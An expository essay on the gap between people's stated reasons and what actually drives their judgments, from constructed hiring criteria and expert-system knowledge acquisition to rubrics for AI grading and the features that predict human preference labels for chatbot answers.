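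People also admit a bias more readily when they approve of it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked people about beliefs such as whether God exists. Participants sometimes said they lacked evidence for beliefs they held and considered morally good. In later experiments, the researchers prompted people to reason in a morally biased way. Participants recognised the influence, approved of it, and didn't think it affected others more than themselves. So the blind spot may depend partly on whether people think a bias is shameful.

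### Asking raters about length and style

None of these researchers asked raters whether an answer's length or tone had swayed them, so applying the results to raters involves some guesswork. Raters will probably under-report influences they consider illegitimate. The NVIDIA raters had instructions that length should not normally affect their choice, so admitting that it had would mean admitting a mistake. But a rater who prefers a gentler answer because they think kindness matters may say so freely.

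This makes a "yes" more informative than a "no". Suppose length influences 60 out of 100 raters and 15 of them admit it, while 4 of the 40 unaffected raters wrongly say it influenced them. Of the 19 who say yes, 15 (79%) are right. But of the 81 who say no, 45 (56%) are wrong, so a denial only lowers the chance that length influenced the rater from 60% to 56%.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Asking raters whether they are more biased than their colleagues encourages the bias blind spot, while asking about a particular choice soon after they make it is closer to what Morris's participants did. Teaching raters about the limits of introspection might make them more modest in their answers, but a developer still wouldn't know which labels were affected by length.

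A developer could use raters' answers to help find the raters whom length affects most, but this would remove only part of the problem. In the example above, keeping only Ben and Chloe, who reported the least influence, would cut the average influence from 12 points to 10. The developer would still need an experiment on length to learn that the true average was 12.

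## Criteria chosen to fit a favoured candidate

Bias can also affect which standard a person applies. Suppose a manager is hiring a construction foreman. Tom has more site experience and Sarah has more education. The manager leans towards Tom because he is a man, decides that experience matters most in a foreman, and hires Tom for his experience. If Tom had been the more educated candidate, the manager would have decided that education mattered most. Psychologists call such a standard a *constructed criterion*.

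The manager may really have applied the experience criterion after settling on it, so the explanation need not be a confabulation. If Tom had lacked experience and everything else had stayed the same, Sarah would probably have got the job, so experience did help drive the choice. "I hired him for his experience" is therefore true but incomplete, because it leaves out Tom's gender, which is why experience counted for so much.

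It is also possible that the manager simply picked Tom and looked for a reason afterwards. To tell the difference, someone could ask the manager to choose between two more applicants, both men, one with more experience and the other with more education. A manager who had really adopted the standard would tend to choose experience again. (Whether the standard would then express the manager's values is a separate question.)

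### The police chief experiments

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reported three studies in which people assessed men and women for jobs stereotypically associated with one gender. The first job was police chief. Applicants were either streetwise and tough or well educated and good at communicating, and the researchers varied which profile the man or the woman had.

Participants saw the same strengths in men and women with the same profile, but varied how much each strength counted. They treated toughness as more important when the man was tough, and education as more important when he was educated, but made no such adjustment for women. In the second study, the job was professor of women's studies, and the adjustment favoured women instead.

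In the final study, some people committed themselves to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This is the best evidence that the criteria had some influence on the decision. If people had chosen the man first and added a reason later, committing to criteria in advance should have made little difference. But being asked for criteria first may also have made people more careful, or warned them that someone would check whether they were consistent.

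People who adjusted their criteria to favour men also tended to think of themselves as more objective. In a 2007 follow-up, Uhlmann and Cohen found that making people feel objective led them to rely more on their sexist beliefs. This fits the introspection illusion, since a manager who favoured a man this way would remember only the sensible thought that experience mattered for the job.

### Why mixed qualifications matter

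Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found similar behaviour in six studies of hiring and college admissions, covering gender and race. In some, people favoured a group they didn't belong to. Norton and colleagues use "casuistry" to mean inflating the value of whatever a preferred candidate is good at, which lets people appear unbiased to others and to themselves.

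*Divided Minds, Divided Morals* (Payne and Cameron, 2015) describes a study that resembles the example of Tom and Sarah. Participants read a set of résumés for a foreman's job. Two stood out, one for education and the other for experience, and the researchers randomly assigned one to a man and the other to a woman. Most participants chose the man. They cited education as the reason for their choice in every version except the one where the woman had more education, when they cited experience instead.

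In later studies, people who had made decisions like this had poorer memory of the criteria they had used. Payne and Cameron suggest that these people may have been fooling themselves as well as others. But their poorer memory could also mean that the criteria played little part in the decision, which would make their explanations closer to confabulation than Uhlmann and Cohen's results suggest.

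In a study Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner reported in 2002, students judged Black and white applicants to a university. The applicants' school achievement and test scores were both strong, both weak or mixed. More prejudiced students discriminated against Black applicants mainly when the record was mixed, and they weighted the two measures in a way that made the discrimination look justified.

Suppose a manager is choosing between Tom, who scores 9 out of 10 for experience and 5 for education, and Sarah, who scores the reverse. If experience counts for 60% of the decision and education for 40%, Tom wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the weights are swapped, Sarah wins by the same margin. Both weightings look reasonable, so the manager can choose the winner by choosing the weights. This wouldn't work if Sarah scored higher on both criteria, because she would win under any weighting.

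### What one justification can't show

Suppose 200 people each choose between a man and a woman for a foreman's job, then name the quality that decided their choice. Everyone sees the same two files, one from a candidate with more education and the other from a candidate with more experience. A researcher puts the man's name on the more educated candidate's file for a random half of the people, and on the more experienced candidate's file for the rest. Everyone chooses the candidate who is stronger on the quality they name.

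| | Named education | Named experience |
|---|---|---|
| Man has more education | 70 | 30 |
| Woman has more education | 40 | 60 |

The share of people who named education drops from 70% when the educated candidate is a man to 40% when the educated candidate is a woman. Only the names differ between the rows, so fair evaluators would have named education about equally often in both. No single justification among the 200 reveals this bias, because each fits the choice it explains and could have come from a fair evaluator. Someone who saw only the top row would also miss it and conclude that most of these people value education.

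The simplest explanation is that, out of every 100 evaluators, 40 would choose the more educated candidate whatever the names, 30 would choose the more experienced one, and 30 would choose the man and cite whichever qualification he was stronger in. Of the 70 who chose the more educated man and cited his education, 30 would have cited experience if the researcher had swapped the names. We can't tell which 30 from their answers. If some evaluators favoured women in the same way, more than 30 must have favoured men, because the comparison measures only the difference between the two groups.

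The comparison also needs many evaluators. With 20 in each row instead of 100, the 95% interval for that 30-point drop would run from about 1 to 59 points.

It is hard to tell from a manager's past hires whether the standards changed to suit a favoured applicant, because the jobs and the applicants changed too, and an employer can't swap the names of real applicants. Changing standards are easier to test for in ratings of chatbot answers. A rater might praise thoroughness when a favourite company's answer is longer and concision when it is shorter, and a developer could check for this by randomly changing which company's name appears on each answer.

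### A larger test with the opposite result

The police chief experiments used small samples. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, ran a much larger version with a preregistered analysis. It combined materials from the first police chief study and the 2007 work on objectivity.

None of the original effects replicated. Men who evaluated the applicants slightly favoured women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and women had no consistent preference. Overall, an applicant's gender did not affect how people saw the applicant's strengths or which criteria they thought important. The team had asked 194 researchers to forecast the results, and 184 of them predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. Their average forecast was a preference for men of 0.36 standard deviations.

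Tierney and colleagues suspect that some men overcorrected because they were afraid of looking sexist. People who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour women, as were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. When the researchers threatened men's self-image beforehand, the men stopped favouring women but didn't start favouring men.

In audit experiments, researchers send employers fictitious applications and count the replies. The employers don't know they are being studied, so fear of looking sexist in a study can't explain their choices. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, combined 57 of these experiments and found that being a woman raised the chance of a callback by 1.2 percentage points on average. That makes the replication less surprising, though an average across so many jobs is weak evidence about police chiefs.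 Audits also record only whether an employer replied, so they can't show whether employers adjust their criteria.

The replication leaves little support for the claim that people adjust their criteria to keep women out of a traditionally male job, at least in this task. The more general idea that people adjust criteria to suit whomever they favour has more support, since participants who saw themselves as highly objective adjusted theirs in the opposite direction, to favour women. Feeling objective may make people more willing to act on whatever leaning they have, and that leaning may have changed since 2005.

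However, that explanation came after the results and rests on a subgroup. A theory that allows a shift in either direction is hard to refute unless researchers find out beforehand whom each person favours. But the absence of an overall shift in criteria isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the men's preference for women was so small that any shift behind it would have been hard to detect. The replication also did not repeat the experiments on foremen or university applicants.

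A more recent experiment did find discrimination against women. In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2025) used a hiring task in which a preference for men could come only from beliefs about how well women would do, not from dislike of women. According to an earlier version of the paper, accurate statistics could not justify the preference either. Some participants, the "explicit discriminators", favoured men even when doing so made their beliefs about women obvious. "Implicit discriminators" favoured men only when the choice was less revealing.

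When a man and a woman apply with identical files, choosing the man strongly suggests that sex influenced the decision, but when their strengths differ, the evaluator can attribute the choice to those strengths. Implicit discriminators may therefore behave much like the manager who hired Tom. But some evaluators who choose this way may know they are discriminating and want to hide it, in which case their stated reasons would be lies. Their choices alone don't show which evaluators are lying.

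### Committing to criteria in advance

Some organisations already advise evaluators to set their criteria before reviewing candidates. In slides on faculty hiring, CCAS (2019), an association of American college deans, told members that deciding the importance of each criterion beforehand "is essential to limit the impact of stereotypes". The evidence for this is weaker than "essential" suggests. In hiring, it comes mainly from Uhlmann and Cohen's commitment study, which the large replication did not repeat.

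Better evidence comes from a different kind of judgment. In a large study by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, people evaluated research on whether home care or day care is better for children. The research used two methods, random assignment and statistical matching. People tended to reject the method of a study that contradicted what they already believed, unless they had said which method they trusted before seeing any results.

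Ebersole's data also suggest that people can construct criteria without wishful thinking. Some participants believed home care was better but used day care or planned to, so they had a reason to hope they were wrong. They still judged the methods in line with their beliefs rather than their hopes, contrary to the findings of an earlier, smaller study.

Some of this is reasonable. If you have good grounds for thinking home care is better, you have some reason to doubt the method of a study that finds the opposite. Similarly, a manager who had watched Tom run building sites for years could learn from his success that experience matters, but a manager who knows only that Tom is a man can't learn anything about the value of experience.

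Committing to hiring criteria in advance works only if evaluators fix the weights as well as the list. A manager who has promised to consider both education and experience can still choose between Tom and Sarah by deciding later which criterion counts for 60%. In *How can we detect hidden forms of gender discrimination?*, Barron and colleagues therefore advise employers to define how they will trade off candidates' merits before they receive any information about them.

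Fixed weights don't prevent bias in the scores. The police chief applicants came with clear descriptions, which left little room to disagree about who was tough. After a real interview, a manager who can't change the weight of "communication skills" can still give Tom an 8 and Sarah a 6.

The main drawback of committing to criteria is that the criteria may be poor. Suppose experience accounts for 70% of how well a foreman does the job, but the manager has committed to giving education 60% of the weight. Choosing between candidates with Tom's and Sarah's scores, this manager will always hire the more educated one, who is the weaker foreman. A manager who always favoured the man would hire the better foreman whenever the man had more experience, which would be half the time if experience were unrelated to gender. In this case, committing to the criteria would make hiring fairer between men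 and women but worse at finding good foremen.

The criteria can also be unfair in themselves. A requirement for an unbroken career could exclude many women even if every evaluator applied it consistently. And a manager who already knows who will apply can tailor the criteria to a favoured candidate beforehand as easily as afterwards.

One compromise is to let evaluators read the files with the names removed. They could then revise the weights if a candidate had a strength they hadn't thought of, such as speaking the language of half the crew, and settle the weights before learning who the candidates were. Uhlmann and Cohen's result gives some support to this, since their participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. Removing names wouldn't work for an internal promotion, where everyone would recognise the files.

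People may not follow the criteria they state in advance. But if an employer has a record of the weight given to each criterion and of each candidate's scores, anyone can work out who should have got the job under those criteria and compare that with who did.

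## Expert rules compared with expert performance

An employer who checks its hires against its stated criteria is comparing its rules with what it actually does. Computer scientists made the same kind of comparison in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built *expert systems*, programs that give specialist advice by applying if–then rules. A programmer would interview a specialist, such as a doctor or a chemist, and turn the answers into rules. If specialists can say how they decide, the program should decide about as well as they do.

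Getting the rules from experts was the hard part. Feigenbaum, in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), named it as one of the field's important problems, and it became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, specialists were confident that they could describe the rules in their heads, but after nearly ten years he could count the systems that were making money on his fingers. His laboratory in Edinburgh found that more complex skills are harder to put into words. He also noticed that experts train apprentices mostly by working through a careful series of examples, and rarely by reciting rules.

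Michie had a stake in this conclusion, because his laboratory had developed software that learned rules from examples, and a version of it was on sale. The slow sales of expert systems could also have had more mundane causes. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, attributes them mainly to the bottleneck, but adds that ordinary databases were far easier to build and maintain. Some specialists did supply workable rules, since Feigenbaum could already cite systems that performed at expert level in science and medicine.

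### A pathologist's rules for soybean diseases

The best-known test of experts' rules is an experiment on soybean diseases that Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published in 1980. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen explained how to diagnose 19 diseases, and the team turned his explanations into rules. Separately, a program worked out its own rules from 307 diagnosed cases, each described by 35 features such as the size of the leaf spots. The team then tried both sets of rules on 376 new cases. Michie gives the results:

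| Rules | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Jacobsen's first rules | 83% |
| Jacobsen's revised rules | 93% |
| The program's rules | Over 99% |

Jacobsen revised his rules after seeing how well the program's rules had performed. When his revised rules still couldn't match them, he adopted the program's rules for his own reference.

These figures compare two sets of rules and don't include Jacobsen's own diagnoses of the 376 plants. They show that his rules could have been better, but not how far the rules fell short of his performance.

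Some of the errors may also have come from the way the team turned words into numbers. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), describe a later version of the system. One of the important symptoms of downy mildew is mildew on the underside of the leaves, and if any important symptom is missing, the disease is "probably not the problem". But the system averaged the scores for the important conditions and made that average count for 80% of the total, with minor symptoms making up the rest. In one example, a plant has mildew on top of its leaves instead. It meets six of the seven important conditions and has one of two minor symptoms, so its score for downy mildew is:

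0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.79

The system needed a score of only 0.65 to suggest a diagnosis, so downy mildew would remain a possible diagnosis. A pathologist who had said that one missing symptom nearly rules out the disease might not recognise this rule as their own. The program's rules used a different format, a different way of combining scores and a threshold of 0.8, although the team chose the scoring that worked best for each set.

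The program may also have learned quirks of its data. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) relays a note by Marion Edwards, who found that the expert's rule for one leaf disease required at least normal rainfall, while the program's required at most normal rainfall. One version of the data matched the expert's rule and another matched the program's. Edwards couldn't reproduce the published results for the expert's rules by hand, but she suspected that her data were not the originals.

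### When a model of the expert beats the expert

The soybean program learned from diagnosed cases. Researchers can also fit a rule to one expert's decisions, right or wrong, using the same general method that recovered Maya's weights from her choices of flat. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found that such a rule can do better than the expert it imitates.

Goldberg used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality questionnaire. He modeled each clinician with the weighted sum of 11 scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings. The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinician they were based on. When he built each model from a tenth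 of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the clinician 72% of the time.

Goldberg's equations show where the difference comes from:

model's accuracy = G × R

clinician's accuracy = G × R × S + C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

R is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46). G is how closely the clinician's weighted sum resembles the best one (0.68), and S is how closely the clinician's ratings follow their own weighted sum (0.77). C is how much the clinician's departures from that sum reflect something real that weighted sums miss (0.08).

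The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Departing from their own weights lowered the typical clinician's accuracy by about 0.07, and the useful part of those departures raised it by about 0.05. Much of the rest of the departures was probably noise from tiredness, boredom and distraction. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians cancels out most of this noise. When Goldberg did this, accuracy rose to 0.35, and a model of the average ratings was no more accurate.

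An expert's decisions are therefore an imperfect standard for judging their rules. If a clinician states a rule and then departs from it on a bad day, the rule may still describe the policy they meant to follow, and it may be a better guide to the patient's condition than the decision they made.

The clinicians may still have been wrong about how they judged. They believed that this questionnaire had to be read as a pattern and that adding up scores would work badly, yet weighted sums matched their ratings fairly closely. But a weighted sum can match someone's judgments without describing how they reached them. Dawes found in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that even sums with equal or intuitively chosen weights predict better than clinical intuition. So the success of Goldberg's models doesn't show that the clinicians used the same weights.

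### What magistrates said about bail

Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, asked English magistrates about their rules, which Goldberg had not done with the clinicians. Magistrates decide whether a defendant whose case is adjourned goes free, with or without conditions such as a curfew, or waits in custody.

In a study by Dhami, 81 magistrates decided 27 invented cases that varied in nine features, then ranked the features by importance. Dhami inferred a second ranking from each magistrate's decisions. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.09. A single feature best described the decisions of 61 magistrates, but only 13 of them had ranked that feature first. About seven would have done so if they had ranked the features at random.

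The inferred rankings were uncertain, though, so a weak match with them doesn't prove that the magistrates lacked insight. For the 70 magistrates who weren't professional lawyers, Dhami's simple rules predicted 65% of decisions in new cases, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Two methods that added up all the features predicted 63% and 59%.

The evidence from real hearings was clearer. Dhami and a colleague watched 342 bail decisions in two courts. In one court, a simple rule correctly predicted about 95% of the decisions set aside for testing. The rule was to grant unconditional bail unless the prosecution, the previous court or the police had opposed it. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) reports that the simple rule predicted better than a more complex model based on due process, and describes this reliance on other parties' positions as "passing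 the buck".

About half of the magistrates later answered a questionnaire about what mattered to them. They mostly named things the law tells them to consider. In the court with the 95% rule, two mentioned the prosecution's request and two mentioned the previous court's decision. Nobody in either court mentioned the police.

That looks like a serious omission, but the study was observational, so it can't show that the prosecution's request influenced the magistrates. Prosecutors and magistrates may have been responding to the same facts. That explanation is less likely because Dhami found no significant link between the earlier decisions and the recorded features of the cases, but the observers could have missed something. The rule also describes a whole court, where 55 magistrates sat in changing groups, whereas individuals answered the questionnaire. *On getting inside the judge's mind*,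 a later paper that Dhami co-wrote, acknowledges that critics can object to research that pools judges in this way.

Other researchers questioned whether the simple rule fitted better, since it had an extra setting that Dhami could adjust to suit the data. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, took account of this criticism when they compared the two kinds of model on 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges. The weighing model did slightly better, but the simple rule came close using only a fraction of the information. Leiser and Schatzberg also wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

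Whether magistrates use one factor or weigh many matters less here than whether they left an important one out.

### Three reasons an expert's rules might fall short

An expert may never have had the rule in words, or may have learned it in words and lost the ability to state it once the skill became automatic. The expert may also be able to state the rule but give the textbook version because of how the question is asked.

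The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that some of what people know was never in words. He called this *tacit knowledge* and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how.

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent looked for this kind of knowledge in experiments they published in 1984. In one task, people managed a simulated sugar factory, choosing the number of workers each turn to keep output at a target of 9,000 tons. Apart from a small random change, output followed a hidden rule:

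output = 2 × workforce − previous output

If the factory's previous output was 6,000 tons, 800 workers would raise it to 10,000, but keeping the same 800 workers would bring it back down to 6,000. With practice, people got better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Teaching them about the factory improved their answers but not their control of it.

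This doesn't prove that their knowledge was unconscious. As Newell and Shanks argued, a test of awareness has to cover the information people actually used. Someone might remember that 800 workers had worked well when output was at 7, and repeat that choice without knowing the general rule. A question about an unfamiliar situation would miss that knowledge. People who control the factory well also spend most of their time near the target, so they see fewer of the situations the questions might cover.

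Ericsson and Simon's model of memory predicts that if an expert's knowledge was once verbal and became automatic, trainees should be able to state rules that experts no longer can. For example, someone who has driven for twenty years may have to sit in the car and try changing gear to recall steps that a learner can recite. But in Dhami's study of invented cases, experienced magistrates' rankings matched their decisions no worse than newer magistrates' rankings did. This is weak evidence against the prediction because the inferred rankings were so uncertain.

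The textbook explanation fits the magistrates best. The law specifies what they should consider, so they can repeat it when asked what they do consider. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of ways to get knowledge out of experts, criticizes system builders for tending to overvalue both textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems.

If experts are describing the textbook method rather than their own, better questions should produce better rules. Jacobsen's improvement from 83% to 93% suggests that he could put some of the missing knowledge into words once he knew his rules had fallen short. If he adjusted them to the same 376 cases, though, the 93% overstates their accuracy. The last few percentage points could reflect tacit knowledge, forgotten steps or facts about the data he never knew.

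Programmers tried many ways of getting past the textbook answer, such as asking about one difficult case or having the specialist think aloud. *First generation expert systems* concludes that no method is best in every situation. In Michie's laboratory, specialists supplied examples, and a program worked out rules from them. The specialists then read the rules and supplied more examples if the rules looked wrong. Michie found that specialists could easily say which measurements were relevant, though they commonly included some that the finished rules didn't need. So experts who can't state a complete rule may still be able to name most of the measurements it uses and spot its mistakes.

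### Rubrics for grading AI answers

Developers now ask experts to write *rubrics*, lists of criteria for grading AI systems' answers. A language model can then apply a rubric to thousands of answers that the expert will never read. This saves a lot of work only if the rubric leads to the verdicts the expert would have given.

Experts may not know all their criteria in advance. In 2024 Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners who were using a tool to build automatic graders. As the practitioners graded outputs, they added criteria and reinterpreted the ones they had, which Shankar's team called *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade answers, but they have to start grading to find out what those criteria are. Someone who asks for short summaries of news stories may not realise they also want dates until they read a summary without one. Such changes can be honest learning,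 but they also let a grader adjust the criteria to suit a favourite, as the manager did for Tom.

Criteria set in advance can still work well for narrow questions. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested AI agents on open research problems, the team completed the rubrics before the scientists had seen any AI-written papers. An automatic grader using the rubrics agreed with the scientists on all 41 judgments of whether a paper had followed the direction they set. (With only 41 judgments, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 91%.)

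The rubrics did less well when the scientists read the papers as reviewers and listed their major weaknesses. The rubrics had a relevant criterion for 97% of these weaknesses, and the grader's verdict matched the scientist's on 80% of those, so together they caught about 78% of the weaknesses. They missed the most in the papers that the scientists criticised most. One scientist complained that a paper didn't tell a story, and the team leaves judgments like that to human reviewers.

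A rubric can reproduce an expert's overall verdict but may not reproduce the reasons behind that verdict. In *iRULER* (2026), an AI system that graded essays with a rubric agreed closely with two writing tutors on total scores (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.76 for a text-based version without the rubric format. Agreement on individual criteria was lower, at 0.53 to 0.73. If the AI is too generous about grammar and too harsh about structure, the errors can cancel out and leave the total correct.

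People and models may also interpret the same criterion differently. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts rated a rubric item as completely covered 12% of the time, while GPT-4.1-mini did so 26% of the time. Still, AI judges agreed more with the experts' choices between answers when they used rubrics. *ResearchQA* took its rubrics from published survey articles, so, as with the soybean rules, useful criteria didn't have to come from the experts.

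Experts don't always prefer rubrics written by other experts. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared expert-written and automatically generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which. All three tended to prefer the generated ones. Two of them chose the expert's rubric mostly on a set of questions where it was less detailed than the generated one, and the third chose it only where it was more detailed. These choices show which rubrics the analysts would like to use, but not which would reproduce their verdicts. Some of the expert rubrics also contained confirmed errors, so a rubric can give a different verdict from its author's because of a simple mistake.

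Experts' judgments may also depend on things they would never put in a rubric. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared AI-written surveys of research on their outlines, content and references. Their preference on content matched their preference on outline 69% of the time, but matched their preference on references only 56% of the time. The team suspects that section titles and headings influenced the judgments of content. But a well-organised survey may simply have better content, and testing this would require changing only the headings.

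## What raters say they value and what predicts their preference labels

Raters who compare chatbot answers rarely write a rubric, but a dataset may contain other statements of what is supposed to matter. The developer gives raters guidelines, a survey may ask how much they care about accuracy or creativity in general, and they may have to write a reason for each choice, as the Moon rater did. These statements can conflict, for example when a rater follows guidelines they disagree with.

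The guidelines can also influence the reasons raters give. In the NVIDIA dataset, 38.0% of the justifications for choices about code mentioned length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general questions. Wang and colleagues think this is because the coding guidelines drew attention to whether an answer had enough comments to explain the code. The guidelines may have made raters care more about detail, or only mention it more.

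Checking for specific errors may also change how raters judge overall quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of raters checked each answer for a list of errors before scoring its overall quality, and another group only scored quality. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the second group's. Checking the list seems to have led raters to give those errors more weight, though raters who had just reported an error may also have wanted their score to match.

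### General priorities and particular choices

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked the same 1,500 people in 75 countries about their general priorities and their reasons for particular choices. Participants first used a slider to rate how important they thought qualities such as being factual or creative were. They then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose and rated up to four answers to their opening message. The researchers didn't define a good answer for them, and told the chatbots to keep answers to about 50 words so that length would be less likely to affect the ratings. After each conversation, participants rated how well their top-rated chatbot had done on each quality and how much that quality had affected their choice.

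People's general priorities were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone may also care about safety but never discuss anything dangerous. The relationship could also be weak because people's priorities barely differed, as with the imagined home buyers who all cared about price. On average, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, and most gave similar answers.

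The reasons people gave for choosing an answer closely matched their opinions of it. For example, people who thought an answer was well written tended to say they chose it for the writing. But they might have said this even if all four answers were equally well written, in which case the writing could not have decided the choice.

Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how a chatbot should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That suggests stable priorities, but the choice-blindness studies found that people often accept opinions falsely presented as their own. Even a stable priority may have little effect on someone's ratings.

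### Estimating what predicts a label

Researchers can estimate what predicts the labels in much the same way as they estimated Maya's weights from her choices of flat. They measure how the two answers differ on several features and give each difference a weight. The total, z, takes the place of the gap in scores in the formula for reward models. Suppose the result for a set of raters is:

z = 0.5L + 0.8F + 0.4M + 0.3T + 0.2S

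L is how much longer A is than B, in hundreds of words, and F is how many more factual errors B contains than A. M is 1 if only A has headings or lists, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. T is the difference in how confident the answers sound, and S is the difference in how far they agree with the user, with each answer scored from 1 to 5 on both.

Suppose the longer Moon answer has 300 more words than the shorter one and one more factual error, but is otherwise the same. Then z is 0.5 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.7, and about 67% of raters would choose the longer answer. If the answers were the same length, only 31% would choose the one with the extra error. In this model, 160 extra words offset one error. Raters who chose the longer answer and wrote "more accurate" as their reason would be wrong about its accuracy, and would have left out length, the feature that best predicted their choice.

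As with Maya's commute, a feature's influence also depends on how much it varies. If answers in the dataset typically differ by 200 words and half an error, length contributes 1.0 to z and accuracy contributes 0.4. Length would then predict the labels better than accuracy, even though a rater might truthfully say that one factual error bothers them more than a hundred unnecessary words.

### Longer answers and what comes with them

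Length is a strong predictor in recent data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them and where they appeared. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. Refusals or disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. The survey of people's priorities had no question about length.

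These features explained only part of the ratings. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position accounted for 19.5% of the variation within conversations. Adding rough measures of other qualities of the text raised this to 22.6%, adding length, formatting and refusals instead raised it to 23.1%, and including everything raised it to 25.6%. Weights from people's first ratings predicted only 54.8% of their later preferences between two answers from the same model, where guessing would get 50%, perhaps because such answers are too alike for the weights to help much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated comparisons after three days preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time, so no model could predict every label.

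In *PRISM-X*, people chose their favourite of four opening answers, and each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. An answer 100 characters longer than three otherwise equal answers would have about a 34% chance of being chosen instead of 25%. But the answers averaged only 262 to 355 characters, depending on the model, so another 100 characters would probably add real information. Several people in the original survey asked for short or concise answers, but they may not be the same people who favoured longer ones, and they may have considered answers of more than 50 words concise.

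The main weakness of feature models is that a feature's weight can reflect the effect of something the model omits. Suppose raters don't care about length, but each useful point in an answer adds 0.4 to z. If 100 extra words contain 1.25 more useful points on average, a model that doesn't count useful points will give length a weight of about 0.5 per 100 words. This is the same weight as in the Moon example, even though padding an answer would have no effect on z. Adding a count of useful points to the model would help only if the count were accurate.

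Errors in measuring accuracy cause a similar problem. If a fact-checker misses many mistakes, the model will tend to underestimate how much raters mind mistakes. It may then give too much weight to length or tone, if these are related to the missed mistakes.

An experiment that changed only length would avoid these problems, but neither of the two experiments described earlier establishes how much padding affects raters' choices. The lengthened documents in the experiment with lawyers may also have differed in content, and Steyvers and his team measured how confident people were in an answer, not which answer they preferred.

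### Making an answer sound sure of itself

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* came closer to an experiment on tone. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively, and also collected answers without these instructions. Raters marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

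| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the higher error rate they found for assertive answers may be due to chance. But the gap between the raters' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

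The instructions changed more than tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without the instruction. Their remaining answers tended to be shorter, which left fewer chances for factual errors. The experiment still shows that raters can miss most of the errors in an answer that sounds confident.

The results of a feature model can depend on who judges accuracy. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but raters choose the one that sounds more confident because it seems more accurate. A model that uses the raters' own judgments of accuracy will give accuracy most of the weight, while one that uses a careful fact-check will give that weight to tone. The same choices can therefore make the raters' stated reason look correct in one analysis and wrong in the other.

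### Features that nobody chose in advance

A model can test only the features that researchers put into it, so in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues used software to look for features in seven collections of preference labels. The software converted each pair of answers into numbers representing how their content differed, then learned to describe the differences using 32 features, about four of which applied to each pair. A language model put the features into words. The researchers then estimated how each feature was related to raters' choices, controlling for length.

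The results varied widely between datasets. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points. But the researchers estimated that 18% of raters in that dataset preferred paragraphs, so the effect estimated for the whole group can be wrong for an individual.

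Weights can also mislead researchers about what people value. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left-wing or centrist.

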